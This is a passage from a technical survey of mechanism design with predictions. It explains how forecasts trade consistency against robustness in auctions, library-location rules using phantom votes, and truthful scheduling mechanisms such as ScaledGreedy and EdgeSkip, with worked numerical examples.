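which is −10 for the first forecast and +10 for the second. The minimum picks out the *weakest type* in the set, the one that adds least to total value. A set can miss the true type entirely and still have a small error. In an auction of many items, a forecaster may be wrong about which items a company wants but right about how much value its participation adds, and this is enough to set a good price. For the same reason, a low error does not mean that the forecast is a good guide to who should get what.

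### Error tolerance

The basic remedy for overestimates is a safety margin. Xu and Lu set the highest predicted bidder's minimum price at her predicted value divided by a number γ, which they call the error tolerance. With a forecast of 100 and γ = 1.25, that price is 80. If her true value is 80 or more, she can still win, and the seller earns at least 80. As long as the ratio error η is at most γ, the mechanism's approximation ratio is at most γη. A larger γ protects against larger errors but gives up more revenue when the forecast is exact.

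The guarantee drops sharply once the forecast's error exceeds the tolerance. Suppose values lie between 1 and 100, and the forecast is 100 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2. If bidder 1's value is 79 and bidder 2's is 1, bidder 1 loses, and the seller earns 1. No deterministic truthful mechanism with a consistency of 1.25 can avoid this. If bidder 1 could win with a bid of 79, she would pay at most 79 when her value is 100, as forecast, and the seller would earn less than the 80 that this consistency requires.

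*Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions* (2023) calls a consistency guarantee that holds only for perfect predictions "too extreme" to be practical. Its error-tolerant mechanism for selling unlimited copies also takes a tolerance γ as input, but the approximation ratio grows only with the logarithm of γ. The designer has to choose γ without knowing the error, and the tolerance guarantee does not specify how bad the result is if the error exceeds γ.

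### The brittleness objection

Balcan and colleagues criticize the coin toss because a mechanism can have good consistency and robustness while its revenue still collapses at the slightest overestimate. Subtracting a fixed margin from the forecast only moves the point where revenue drops. They also show that a mechanism that extracts an agent's full value whenever the forecast is perfect cannot tolerate any overestimate, because it must charge exactly the predicted amount.

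When the forecast is 100 and the rival bid is 40, one version of the random-discount mechanism offers bidder 1 a price of 40, 70, 85 or 92.50, each with probability ¼. Each price after the first halves the remaining gap to 100. If the price exceeds her value, nobody buys. The table compares the expected revenue with that of the fair coin toss.

| Bidder 1's true value | Coin toss | Random discount |
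|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 72 |
| 99 | 20 | 72 |
| 90 | 20 | 49 |
| 80 | 20 | 28 |
| 60 | 20 | 10 |

The random discount does much better when the forecast is slightly too high, and worse when it is far too high. Consistency and robustness alone don't measure the first difference, which is likely to matter more to a seller with a decent forecast.

*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that online algorithms on the frontier can be just as brittle. Even when they aren't, many algorithms can be on the frontier, and their responses to errors can be hard to rank. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) finds that in some problems the designer has to leave the frontier to make performance decline gradually as the error grows.

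The objection is weaker where the outcome can change gradually. When a council places a facility on a street, a small forecast error moves the building only slightly, and Chan and colleagues' bound of 1 + min(1, η) rises gradually from the perfect ratio of 1 as the error η grows.

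## Choosing a location: advice as extra votes

A council plans to build one library and asks its n residents where they live. Each resident wants the library as close as possible. The council may want to minimize the average distance residents travel, or the longest distance, which protects the worst-off resident. It can't correct residents' incentives by paying or charging them, so the location rule itself has to ensure that no resident can gain by lying.

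### Medians and phantom votes

Suppose three residents of a street live at 0, 4 and 10. Building a library at 5, halfway between the two outermost residents, minimizes the longest trip. But if the council builds halfway between the lowest and highest reported locations, the resident at 10 can report 20 and get the library at her door. If the council builds at the median report instead, which is 4 when everyone is truthful, no resident can gain by lying. For example, if the resident at 10 reports any location above 4, the median stays at 4, and if she reports one below 4, the median can only move further from her.

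On a line, the median also minimizes the average distance, so a council with that goal needs no forecast. But the median can make the longest trip twice as long as it would be from the best location, for instance when the residents live at 0, 0 and 10. The computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a longest trip less than twice the optimum. With residents at 0 and 10, such a rule would have to place the library strictly between them, say at 6. If the second resident lived at 6 instead, it would have to place the library strictly between 0 and 6. She could then get the library at her own location by reporting 10, so the rule would not be truthful.

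The council can also add votes of its own, at locations it fixes before anyone reports, and take the median of all the votes. These fixed votes are called *phantom points*. With three residents and two phantoms far to the left, the library goes to the leftmost resident. With one phantom far out on each side, it goes to the ordinary median. Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that n − 1 phantoms are enough to describe every truthful rule on a line that meets two conditions. The rule must ignore who made which report, a property called *anonymity*, and it must never build at a spot when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

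Phantoms don't depend on the reports, so the rule stays truthful when the council uses a forecast to place them. The number it should place at the predicted location depends on which distance it wants to minimize.

### The longest trip on a street

Agrawal and colleagues put all n − 1 phantoms at the predicted best location ô. They call the resulting mechanism MinMaxP. If the leftmost report is x₁ and the rightmost is xₙ, it builds at

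max(x₁, min(xₙ, ô)).

In words, it builds at the predicted location if there are residents on both sides of it, and otherwise at the home nearest to it. For the residents at 0, 4 and 10, it gives these results:

| Prediction | All five votes in order | Library | Longest trip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 4, 5, 5, 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0, 4, 7, 7, 10 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0, 4, 10, 20, 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
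| −3 | −3, −3, 0, 4, 10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A correct prediction is the midpoint between the two outermost residents, so the mechanism builds there and its consistency is 1. Whatever the prediction, the library stands between those two residents, so the longest trip is at most the full distance between them. The best possible location makes the longest trip half that distance, so robustness is 2. No deterministic truthful rule could improve either number. The worst-case guarantee is therefore as good as the best possible without advice, which is rare in this field.

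MinMaxP achieves the bound of 1 + min(1, η) from the previous section, where η is the normalized distance between the predicted and best locations. Chan and colleagues also proved in 2025 that any deterministic truthful mechanism on a line with bounded robustness and a consistency better than 2 must be MinMaxP.

The proof starts from an older result that, under a deterministic truthful rule, the library stays where it is when a resident moves without crossing it. For example, if residents live at 0 and 10 and the prediction is correctly 5, a rule might build the library at 6. If the residents then move to 4 and 6, neither crosses the library, so it stays at 6. The prediction is still correct, but the longest trip is now 2 when it could be 1. A rule with a consistency better than 2 must therefore build exactly at a correct prediction.

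Now let the prediction be 3, with the residents again at 0 and 10. If the rule built to the right of 3, the resident at 0 could report −4, which would make 3 the midpoint and pull the library there. If the rule built to the left of 3, we could move the other resident from 10 to 6 without changing where it builds. The prediction would then be correct, but the library would not be at 3. So the rule must build at 3. Similar steps cover predictions outside the residents' range.

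Walsh (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions*, reaches the same conclusion for anonymous rules by analyzing the phantoms. Suppose the prediction is 5 and the council puts one phantom there and the other at 3. If the residents live at 3, 3 and 7, the prediction is correct, but the median of the five votes is 3, so the longest trip is 4 instead of 2. Moving one phantom off the prediction raises the consistency from 1 to 2. A council that only half trusts its forecast cannot express that by moving only some of the phantoms.

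### Other objectives on the same street

MinMaxP looks worse under other objectives. Walsh considers a street of length 1 and defines a resident's utility as 1 minus the distance to the library. With residents at 0 and 1 and a prediction of 0, MinMaxP places the library at 0. The far resident gets a utility of 0, although both could have had ½, so the robustness for the lowest utility is unbounded. Walsh addresses this by moving extreme predictions inwards, to the nearest point between γ and 1 − γ. For γ = ¼, this gives a consistency of about 1.17 and a robustness of 2.5 for the lowest utility. However, the uniqueness result implies that any such adjustment raises the consistency for the longest trip to 2. The unbounded ratio also depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If utility were 2 minus the distance, the far resident would get 1 from the same library, when both could have had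 1.5.

MinMaxP has a more serious weakness when the objective counts everyone's trip. Chan and colleagues study a family of costs between the total distance and the longest trip, including the square root of the sum of squared distances. MinMaxP is again the only deterministic truthful mechanism with a consistency of 1 and bounded robustness, but its robustness now worsens as the number of residents grows. Suppose 99 people live at 10, one lives at 0, and the forecast is 0. MinMaxP builds at 0 because one resident lives there, and the square-root cost is ten times the lowest possible. The ordinary median's cost is never more than √2 times the lowest possible on this measure. MinMaxP does so badly here because, with n − 1 phantoms, a single resident can be enough to confirm a bad forecast, which does limited harm when only the longest trip counts but far more when the other 99 trips count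 too.

### Lotteries and richer forecasts

Without advice, a lottery can do better than a factor of 2 for the longest trip. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's mechanism builds at the leftmost resident with probability ¼, at the rightmost with probability ¼ and at the midpoint with probability ½, so the expected longest trip is at most 1.5 times the best possible. The lottery is truthful only in expectation. With residents at 0 and 10, the right-hand resident travels 5 on average if she is honest. If she reports 14, the midpoint moves closer to her, to 7, but the library might be built at 14, and her average is still 5. If she knew beforehand that the midpoint would be drawn, she would exaggerate.

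Balkanski and colleagues run this lottery with probability 2δ and MinMaxP otherwise, where δ is between 0 and ½. The mixture reaches the frontier described in the previous section, with consistency 1 + δ and robustness 2 − δ. Even a forecast of every home cannot improve on these pairs, because two residents can lie in different directions.

Suppose the forecast places two residents at 0 and 20, but they live at 0 and 10. If the right-hand resident reports 20, the forecast looks correct. A consistency of 1 + δ then requires the library to be within 10δ, on average, of the midpoint, 10, which is her true home. If instead only the left-hand resident lies, reporting −10, the midpoint becomes 0, his true home. A robustness better than 2 − δ then requires the library to be less than 10(1 − δ) from him on average. A truthful mechanism must treat both residents at least this well when they are honest,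 so their average trips must add up to less than 10. This is impossible because they live 10 apart, so their trips add up to at least 10 wherever the library stands.

Some detailed forecasts are less useful than a single good point. Balkanski and colleagues consider a council that knows exactly where every resident lives except one, who lives at an end of the street. With this forecast, no deterministic truthful mechanism can get a consistency better than 2, and no randomized one can get below 1.5. Mechanisms can achieve both ratios without any forecast. Almost all the useful information for minimizing the longest trip is in the locations of the two end homes, and the forecast lacks one of them.

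When forecasts are moderately bad, it is hard to improve on the lottery alone. Chan and colleagues prove that if the error η may be as large as ½, no randomized truthful mechanism guarantees a ratio better than 1.5. A council that only cares about this guarantee might as well ignore the forecast if it expects larger errors.

It may still prefer MinMaxP to guard against collusion. Under MinMaxP, no group of residents on a line can misreport so that one member gains and none loses. The lottery lacks this protection. If residents at 0, 1 and 2 all report 1, the library goes to 1 for certain. The middle resident gains, and the other two travel the same distance on average as before. Chan and colleagues prove that no mechanism with this protection can have a robustness better than 2, even if it randomizes.

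### The longest trip on a map

For homes on a map, Agrawal and colleagues apply MinMaxP to each of the two coordinates separately, again with n − 1 phantoms at the prediction. This places the library at the point nearest to the prediction within the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the homes. They call this the Minimum Bounding Box mechanism. It is truthful because a lie cannot bring either coordinate of the library closer to that of the liar's home.

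The location that minimises the longest trip is the centre of the smallest circle around all the homes. This centre always lies inside the rectangle, so the mechanism builds there when the prediction is correct, and consistency is 1. If the circle has radius r, the rectangle fits inside the square drawn around the circle, whose corners are √2·r from the centre. The library is therefore at most √2·r from the centre, and no resident is more than r + √2·r from the library, so robustness is 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

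This can happen with three residents at (0, 1), (1, 0) and about (−0.71, −0.71), who all live at a distance of 1 from the best location, (0, 0). If the forecast is (1, 1), the mechanism builds there, because (1, 1) is a corner of the rectangle. The third resident then has to travel 2.41.

The ratio is much better when the error is small. Moving the prediction moves the library by at most the same distance, so the ratio is at most 1 + η and never exceeds 1 + √2.

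Taking the ordinary median in each coordinate gives a ratio of 2 without any forecast. Perfect consistency therefore worsens robustness on a map, though not on a street. Agrawal and colleagues prove that any deterministic, anonymous, truthful mechanism with consistency better than 2 has robustness of at least 1 + √2, so accepting imperfect consistency does not avoid the loss if consistency stays better than 2. The proof uses the fact that a mechanism with bounded robustness must build at the residents' home if they all live in the same place, because the best possible cost is then zero. By a theorem from the 1990s, every deterministic, truthful, anonymous mechanism with this property takes medians in each coordinate, using n − 1 phantoms.

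Suppose one of these phantoms is away from the prediction, say below it. Suppose also that n − 1 residents are directly below the prediction, level with the highest such phantom, and the last resident is equally far above the prediction. The prediction is correct, but at least n of the 2n − 1 votes are at or below the level of the n − 1 residents, so the library goes there and the last resident travels twice as far as necessary. To avoid this, all the phantoms must be at the prediction, and the earlier example with three residents then gives a ratio of 2.41. Balkanski and colleagues extend the result to predictions of every resident's home, so more detail does not help here either.

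Chan and colleagues get intermediate guarantees by choosing randomly between the bounding box and the coordinatewise median. If they use the median with probability q, consistency is 1 + q and robustness is 1 + q + √2(1 − q). For q = 1/2, these are 1.5 and about 2.21.

Balkanski and colleagues instead use a forecast that names the residents who would have the longest trip if the library stood in the best place, but not where they live. Usually there are two or three of them. These residents report their locations, and the mechanism places the library at the average of those locations with probability ½, and otherwise at one of them, chosen at random. It is truthful in expectation, with a consistency of about 1.67 and a robustness of 2. The coin toss of Chan and colleagues has a robustness of about 2.14 at the same consistency, so predicting these residents gives a slightly better guarantee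 here than predicting a location.

Nobody knows how far these pairs are from the best possible. Balkanski and colleagues prove that a randomized truthful mechanism with consistency 1 cannot have robustness better than 2. For mechanisms without advice, they could only show that the ratio is at least 1.118, while the best mechanism they knew has a ratio of 2 − 1/n.

### The average trip: choosing the number of votes

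If the council wants to minimize the average distance on a map, the number of phantoms becomes a useful dial. Without advice, the coordinatewise median has a ratio of √2, the best that any deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve. Agrawal and colleagues choose a confidence level c between 0 and 1, add cn votes at the prediction, and take the median in each coordinate. Their proof shows that the worst cases have a simple form, with the residents in three clusters, and gives

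- consistency = √(2c² + 2) / (1 + c)
- robustness = √(2c² + 2) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.5, a town of 100 residents gets 50 extra votes. The library moves to one side of the prediction only if more than 75 residents live on that side. The table gives this threshold as a share of residents for several values of c.

| c | Share of residents needed to outvote the prediction | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
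| 0 | over 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | over 62.5% | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | over 75% | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 0.8 | over 90% | 1.01 | 9.06 |

Eight residents are enough to produce the robustness figure for c = 0.5. Six live at (0, 1), one at (−⅓, 0) and one at (⅓, 0), and the forecast is (0, 0), which gets four extra votes. Six of the twelve votes have a vertical coordinate of 1 and six have 0. The mechanism breaks ties in favour of the smaller coordinate, so it builds at (0, 0), and the residents travel 6.67 in total. If the library were at (0, 1), the six would travel nothing and the other two would travel a total of 2.11, so the mechanism's total is 3.16 times as large.

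The first extra votes offer by far the best tradeoff. Raising c from 0 to 0.25 reduces the possible loss under a correct forecast from 41% to 17% and raises the worst-case ratio by about 37%. Raising c from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces that loss by at most 5 percentage points and nearly triples the worst-case ratio.

No deterministic anonymous truthful mechanism has a better pair of consistency and robustness guarantees. Such a mechanism can place its phantoms anywhere, but Agrawal and colleagues show that only their balance around the prediction matters. Achieving the consistency for a given c requires at least cn more phantoms level with or above the prediction than below it. When the prediction is wrong, the same surplus can outvote the residents, which leads to the stated robustness.

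Between the two extremes, the ratio is at most the consistency plus η, where η is now the prediction's distance from the best location divided by the average trip from the best location. With c = 0.5 and a prediction that is off by a fifth of the average trip, the ratio is at most about 1.25.

### Turning the map at random

A flaw of the coordinatewise median is that its result depends on which way the map is turned. In an example from Barak, two equally large groups live at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one resident lives at (0, 0). If each group has 100 people, both medians are 0, so the library goes to (0, 0) and residents travel 200 in total. Putting the library halfway between the two groups would reduce the total to about 142. If we turn the map by 45 degrees before taking medians, the library goes to that halfway point.

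Barak turns the map by a random angle, because with a fixed angle, such as 45 degrees, another town could still have the bad layout. The mechanism is universally truthful because residents cannot influence the angle, and once the angle is drawn, the rule is an ordinary coordinatewise median. Its expected ratio is exactly 4/π, or about 1.27, compared with √2 ≈ 1.41 for the best deterministic mechanism.

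The proof uses *grid distance*, the distance people would travel if they could only move parallel to the two axes. For any given angle of the axes, the coordinatewise median minimizes the total grid distance. Grid distance is never shorter than straight-line distance, and averaged over all angles it is 4/π times as long. The total straight-line distance to the library is therefore, on average, at most 4/π times the best possible.

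Barak then adds cn votes at the prediction and turns the map at random as before. The expected ratio is at most the smallest of four terms:

- √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) + η
- (4/π)(1 + cη)
- √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c)
- (4/π)(1 + c)/(1 − c)

The first and third terms are the bounds of Agrawal and colleagues, which still hold at every angle. The second and fourth are new. Barak concludes that random rotation breaks the deterministic barrier for mechanisms with advice as well. The bounds do break it, but the new terms help less than this conclusion suggests.

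For a perfect prediction, the second term is smaller than the first only if c is below about 0.118. For an arbitrary prediction, the fourth is smaller than the third for the same values of c. In that range, consistency is 4/π and robustness is (4/π)(1 + c)/(1 − c), which is larger than 4/π. A council that ignores the forecast and turns the map at random gets 4/π on both measures, so it does at least as well. Above 0.118, the bounds on consistency and robustness are the same as without rotation.

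The remaining gain is at intermediate errors. Barak's calculation gives an improvement for c between 0.118 and 0.785 once η exceeds a threshold, which is about 0.60 for c = 0.5. The bounds for that value of c are:

| Error η | Extra votes, fixed axes | Extra votes, random axes | No advice, random axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.27 |
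| 2 | 3.05 | 2.55 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 1.27 |

Rotation stops improving the bound at an error of about 2.97, where both bounds reach the same cap. Throughout the range where rotation helps, the council would have done better to ignore the forecast. But the council doesn't know the error in advance, so if it chose c = 0.5 for the result in the first row, rotation still gives it a better guarantee when the error falls in this range. These are upper bounds, so the rotated mechanism may do better than they guarantee.

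Suppose the council flips a fair coin to choose between the deterministic mechanism with c = 0.25 and random axes without advice, which has the 4/π guarantee. This mixture is universally truthful, and averaging the two mechanisms' guarantees gives it a consistency of 1.22 and a robustness of 1.61. The best deterministic mechanism with the same consistency has a robustness of about 1.75, so the mixture offers a better tradeoff between consistency and robustness.

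### Forecasts of individual homes

A council with an old census has a forecast of every home instead of a single point. Barak and colleagues treat it as a MAC forecast, in which all but a fraction δ of the predicted homes are approximately right. For one facility on a map and the average trip, their mechanism either builds at the best location for the predicted homes, without consulting the residents, or ignores the forecast and takes the coordinatewise median of the reports. It chooses whichever has the better guarantee for the given δ. Since δ does not depend on the reports, the mechanism is truthful. Its ratio is at most

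min{1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ), √2},

apart from a small term for the approximate errors.

The first part works because a small share of wrong predictions has little effect on the location that minimizes total distance. On a line, that location is the median. If 5 of 100 predicted homes are wrong, the median moves past only a few homes, even if each error is a thousand miles. Similarly, Barak proves that adding cn arbitrary points to n correct ones gives a location whose total distance is at most (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the minimum. The bound for MAC forecasts is the same expression with c = 2δ, as if each wrong home were one point removed and one added.

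With random axes, Barak replaces √2 by 4/π in the second part, so the guarantee becomes min{1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ), 4/π}. If 5% of the census is wrong, building from the census alone has a ratio of at most 1.22, which is still better than 4/π (about 1.27). But because the mechanism without advice has improved, the reports become the safer choice at an error rate of about 6% instead of about 8.6%, so the census is useful in fewer cases.

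The guarantee also assumes that the council knows δ or an upper limit for it. If the council believes that 5% of the homes are wrong but the true figure is 60%, the mechanism still relies on the census, and the library can end up arbitrarily far from everybody. The minimum in the formula helps only when the council knows the census is poor, so it is not a robustness guarantee in the usual sense, which would have to hold for every forecast.

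### Two facilities

With two libraries, each resident uses the nearer one, and truthful mechanisms become much weaker. For total distance on a line, the best ratio a deterministic truthful mechanism can achieve without predictions is n − 2. Xu and Lu's mechanism has a consistency of 1 + n/2 and a robustness of 2n − 1. In a town of 100, those ratios are 51 and 199, compared with 98 without advice. For six residents or fewer, its consistency is no better than the ratio without advice.

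Xu and Lu's mechanism builds the first library at the reported home of one resident, called the *dictator*. In an existing truthful mechanism, any resident can be the dictator, and Xu and Lu use a forecast of all the homes to select a good one. They compute the best two locations for the predicted homes and choose the resident predicted to live at the busier one. Let d_A be the distance from the dictator to the furthest resident on the left, and d_B the distance to the furthest on the right. If d_A is at most d_B, the second library goes a distance of max(2d_A, d_B) to the right of the first. Otherwise, it goes a distance of max(d_A, 2d_B) to the left.

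Suppose six residents live at 0, three at 100 and one at 110. The best locations are 0 and 100, with a total distance of 10. With a perfect forecast, the mechanism picks a dictator at 0 and builds the second library at 110, where the furthest resident lives. The three residents at 100 now travel 10 each, and the total is 30. In general, the busier library is in the right place, but the consistency includes a factor of n/2 because each of the up to n/2 residents who use the other library may travel further by as much as the entire optimal total.

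The same approach can't easily do much better. Chan and colleagues cite a known result that, for two facilities without predictions, the only deterministic, anonymous, truthful mechanism with a bounded ratio builds at the leftmost and rightmost homes. Since only one mechanism qualifies, a prediction can't be used to choose among several. To use a prediction, the designer must give up anonymity, as Xu and Lu do by choosing a dictator, give up bounded robustness, or use randomization. For three or more facilities, Chan and colleagues note that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a bounded ratio.

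Xu and Lu left open whether a mechanism with bounded robustness for total distance could have a consistency that grows more slowly than n. Walsh says his mechanisms answer this question, but his results are for different objectives and do not settle it. His deterministic mechanism receives two predicted locations and applies MinMaxP to each. Measured by the lowest utility, its consistency is 1 and its robustness is 1.5, but its robustness for the longest trip is unbounded. If two residents live at 0 and 1 and the predictions are 0.4 and 0.6, each has to travel 0.4, when neither needed to travel at all. Walsh's randomized mechanism has bounded robustness for the longest trip only at the setting where it never uses the predictions.

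Barak and colleagues combine randomization with a MAC forecast. A few errors can ruin a plan for two facilities that relies on the forecast alone, as their example with one false home a million miles away shows. If every facility serves a substantial share of the residents, they recover a guarantee like the one for a single facility. For the general case on a line, they give a randomized truthful mechanism that beats the best earlier one without predictions. In part of their analysis, they treat one facility as already fixed and study how to place the second.

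### Residents who count for more

A council may want some reports to count more than others, such as one from a school with many pupils. If these weights are public, the extra votes still work for the average trip. A report with weight 3 counts as three votes at the same point. Whoever submits it still cannot gain by lying, because moving all three votes can only push the median away from their address. The council adds votes at the prediction equal to c times the total weight, and the guarantees are the same as before.

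When participants on a street have different weights, using a prediction to minimize the longest trip weakens the worst-case guarantee. Suppose a resident with weight 1 lives at 0, a school with weight 9 stands at 10, and the council wants to minimize the largest weighted distance. The best location is 9, where both have a weighted distance of 9. MinMaxP builds there if the prediction is correct. But if the prediction is −3, it builds at 0, and the school's weighted distance is 90, ten times the optimum. In general, MinMaxP's robustness is 1 plus the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Building at the address with the largest weight is truthful, needs no prediction, and keeps the largest weighted distance within twice the optimum.

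## Scheduling and path buying: advice as weights on reports

A computing centre must assign m jobs to n machines that belong to different owners. Machine i needs pᵢⱼ hours for job j, and only its owner knows this. The machines are *unrelated*, meaning that a machine that is quick at one job may be slow at another. The centre wants to minimise the makespan, the time when the busiest machine finishes. Unlike the council with its library, the centre can pay the owners. An owner's utility is the payment minus the hours the machine works. The payments only give owners a reason to be honest and don't count towards the makespan.

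If the centre knew all the times, a 1990 algorithm by Jan Karel Lenstra, David Shmoys and Éva Tardos would quickly find a schedule at most twice as long as the best one. When only the owners know them, the best ratio for a deterministic truthful mechanism with n machines is n, which VCG achieves by giving each job to the machine that reports the shortest time for it. This minimizes the total work, which is at most n times the best makespan, but one machine may do all of it. Suppose one of ten machines needs 59 minutes for each of ten jobs and the others need an hour. The faster machine gets every job and runs for almost ten hours, although the jobs could have been finished in an hour with one on each machine.

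With a good forecast, the centre could anticipate this and spread the jobs out. It could even ignore the reports and use the schedule that is best for the forecast, but a bad forecast could then make the makespan arbitrarily long. Researchers have mostly used the forecast to weight the reports instead.

### A handicap for each machine and job

Before anyone reports, the centre uses the forecast to choose a positive weight rᵢⱼ for every machine i and job j. It then gives job j to the machine with the lowest score, which is rᵢⱼ times the reported time. Each job is auctioned separately, and the winner receives its threshold payment, the longest time it could have reported and still won. This is an affine maximizer applied job by job, so it is truthful for any weights.

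Suppose a job is forecast to take 2 hours on machine 1 and 1 hour on machine 2. The centre wants machine 1 to do the job because machine 2 will be busy with other work. The centre therefore gives machine 1 a weight of 1 and machine 2 a weight of 2, and breaks ties in favour of machine 1.

| True times | Scores | Winner | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1, as forecast | 2 and 2 | Machine 1 | 2 |
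| 2 and 0.5 | 2 and 1 | Machine 2 | 1 |
| 10 and 1 | 10 and 2 | Machine 2 | 5 |

When machine 2's true time is 0.5, it wins with any report below 1, so its owner receives 1 for half an hour of work. The owner of machine 1 could take the job back only by reporting 1 or less, and would then receive 1 for two hours of work. In the last row, machine 1 is so slow that it loses the job despite the forecast. But if the true times are 2 and 1.01, machine 1 gets the job even though it takes almost twice as long. Larger weights make the planned schedule more secure when the forecast is right but allow worse assignments when it is wrong.

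With two machines, this trade-off is easy to calculate. Chan and colleagues start from the best schedule for the forecast and let the planned machine keep each job unless the other one is more than λ times as fast. With λ = 2, if the forecast is right and the best makespan is T, a machine spends at most T hours on its own planned jobs. Jobs that move to it would have taken at most T hours on the other machine and take less than half as long here, so its total is at most 1.5T and the consistency is 1.5. If the forecast is wrong, the optimal schedule may put some of a machine's jobs on the other one, but they take at most twice as long as they would there. The machine therefore spends at most one optimal makespan on jobs that the optimal schedule also gives it and two on the rest, so the robustness is 3. In general, a consistency of C between 1 and 2 requires λ = 1/(C−1) and gives a robustness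 of C/(C−1).

### From two machines to many

With n machines, each machine can attract jobs from n − 1 others, so the handicaps must be larger to prevent this. Christodoulou and colleagues analyse this case for a centre that has only a recommended assignment. Their mechanism, AllocationScaledGreedy, gives the recommended machine for each job a weight of 1 and every other machine a weight of n/β, where β is between 1 and n.

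If the recommendation is optimal, the machines' planned work totals at most n times the best makespan. A job moves only to a machine that is at least n/β times as fast, so the jobs that move to any one machine add at most about β times the best makespan. Consistency is therefore β + 1, or more exactly 1 + β(n−1)/n. If the recommendation is bad, each job may take n/β times as long as on its best machine, and all the jobs may end up on one machine, so robustness is n²/β. With ten machines, β = 1 gives a consistency of 1.9 and a robustness of 100, while β = 5 gives 5.5 and 20. At β = 10 all weights are equal, so the mechanism is VCG, and consistency and robustness are both 10.

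Christodoulou and colleagues prove that no weighted mechanism with this advice can improve on this trade-off by more than a constant factor. The advice does not reveal which other machines are much faster at a job, so the centre has to handicap all of them.

Xu and Lu gave the first scheduling mechanism with predictions, using a forecast of all nm processing times. They cap each predicted time at n/γ times the shortest predicted time for the same job, where γ is between 1 and n, and compute the best schedule for the capped times. If the cap did not change a job's time on the machine assigned by this schedule, that machine gets a weight of γ²/n² and the others get 1. If it did, the assigned machine is too slow, and the mechanism favours the machine with the shortest predicted time by giving it a weight of γ/n.

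For γ = 1, the consistency is just under 2 and the robustness is n³. Any two weights for a job differ by a factor of at most n², and one machine may get every job, which contributes another factor of n. A weight of γ/n for the planned machine would be enough to keep the planned schedule when the forecast is perfect, and the same argument would then give a robustness of n²/γ. Xu and Lu use the smaller weight as a margin against forecasting errors.

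### ScaledGreedy: moving jobs before setting weights

In *Strategyproof Scheduling with Predictions* (2022), Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan lowered the robustness to 2n. They begin with a simpler mechanism that bases each weight on the prediction. If a machine is predicted to do a job s times as fast as the planned machine, its weight is s, kept between 1 and n. This mechanism's robustness is still n², because a machine may face many competitors with large weights at once.

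Their main mechanism, ScaledGreedy, reduces the number of large weights by changing the plan. If another machine is 50 times as fast at a job, it needs a weight of 50 to keep it from winning. If the centre plans to give that machine the job in the first place, no such weight is necessary. The mechanism works as follows, with a parameter γ that is usually 1:

1. Compute a *reference schedule* for the forecast with the 1990 algorithm. Call its predicted makespan T.
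2. List every case where some machine is predicted to be faster at a job than the job's reference machine, with the largest speedups first.
3. Go down the list and move each job to the faster machine, unless the job has already moved or the machine is closed. A machine closes when the jobs moved to it reach a predicted total of γT hours.
4. Set weights that protect the resulting *target schedule*. If a machine is predicted to be s times as fast as a job's target machine, its weight is s. All other weights are 1.
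5. Collect the reports and give each job to the machine with the lowest score.

The reports don't affect anything before the last step, so the mechanism is truthful. With a correct forecast, it carries out the target schedule. Each machine then has at most T hours of reference jobs, at most γT hours of jobs moved to it before it closed, and the job that closed it, which takes less than T hours. The total is at most (2+γ)T, and T is at most twice the best makespan, so for γ = 1 the consistency is 6.

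The robustness proof bounds the sum of the large weights. If machine i still has a weight of 50 for some job, it must have closed earlier, because otherwise the job would have moved there. It closed after receiving at least γT hours of jobs that it does at least 50 times as fast as their reference machines, so those jobs took up at least 50γT hours of the reference schedule. The whole reference schedule contains at most nT hours, so if we take one large weight from each machine, the weights add up to at most n/γ. The ordinary weights add at most n to this sum. A machine's load under a wrong forecast is therefore at most n(1+1/γ) times the best makespan, or 2n times for γ = 1.

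### EdgeSkip: skipping a job that does not fit

Chan and colleagues improved this result in 2026 by changing one step. In ScaledGreedy, a machine accepts the job that takes it over the limit and then closes. In their mechanism, EdgeSkip, it skips that job and stays open for later jobs that fit. Consider three machines and four jobs, with these predicted times in hours:

| Job | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C | Reference machine |
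|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 8 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 3.5 | A |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 10 | C |

The reference schedule takes 10 hours, which is the best possible because of job 4. Machine C is faster than the reference machine at job 1 (by a factor of 2), job 2 (1.25) and job 3 (1.14). With γ = 1, its limit for extra work is 10 hours. Both mechanisms move job 1, which adds 3 hours. ScaledGreedy then moves job 2, which takes the extra work past the limit to 11 hours, and closes the machine. EdgeSkip skips job 2 because it would exceed the limit, and moves job 3 instead. If the forecast is right, machine C works for 21 hours under ScaledGreedy and 16.5 under EdgeSkip, compared with 10 hours for the reference schedule. The added time comes from protecting against a bad forecast, which reduces the largest weight from 2 to 1.25 or less.

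Because the extra work never exceeds γT, EdgeSkip has a consistency of 4 for γ = 1, compared with 6 for ScaledGreedy. Its robustness is 2n − 2, which is harder to prove because a machine may skip a large job when it has received little work. Chan and colleagues count the skipped job together with the accepted ones and organize the skipped jobs into trees so that no work counts twice. If the centre raises γ to 2, EdgeSkip has the same consistency as ScaledGreedy, and its robustness for ten machines is 13.5 instead of 20.

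Between these two results, *Parsimonious Predictions for Strategyproof Scheduling* (Cole, Gupta and Jangir, 2025) showed that most of the forecast is unnecessary. For n machines and m jobs, its mechanism needs only 1 + n + m numbers: the best makespan, one value for each machine and one recommended machine for each job. For 10 machines and 200 jobs, this is 211 numbers instead of 2,000. The machine values come from the dual of an optimization problem and roughly measure how scarce each machine's time is. The mechanism is C-consistent and n(2 + 1/(C−2))-robust for any C above 2, so a consistency of 4 gives a robustness of 2.5n.

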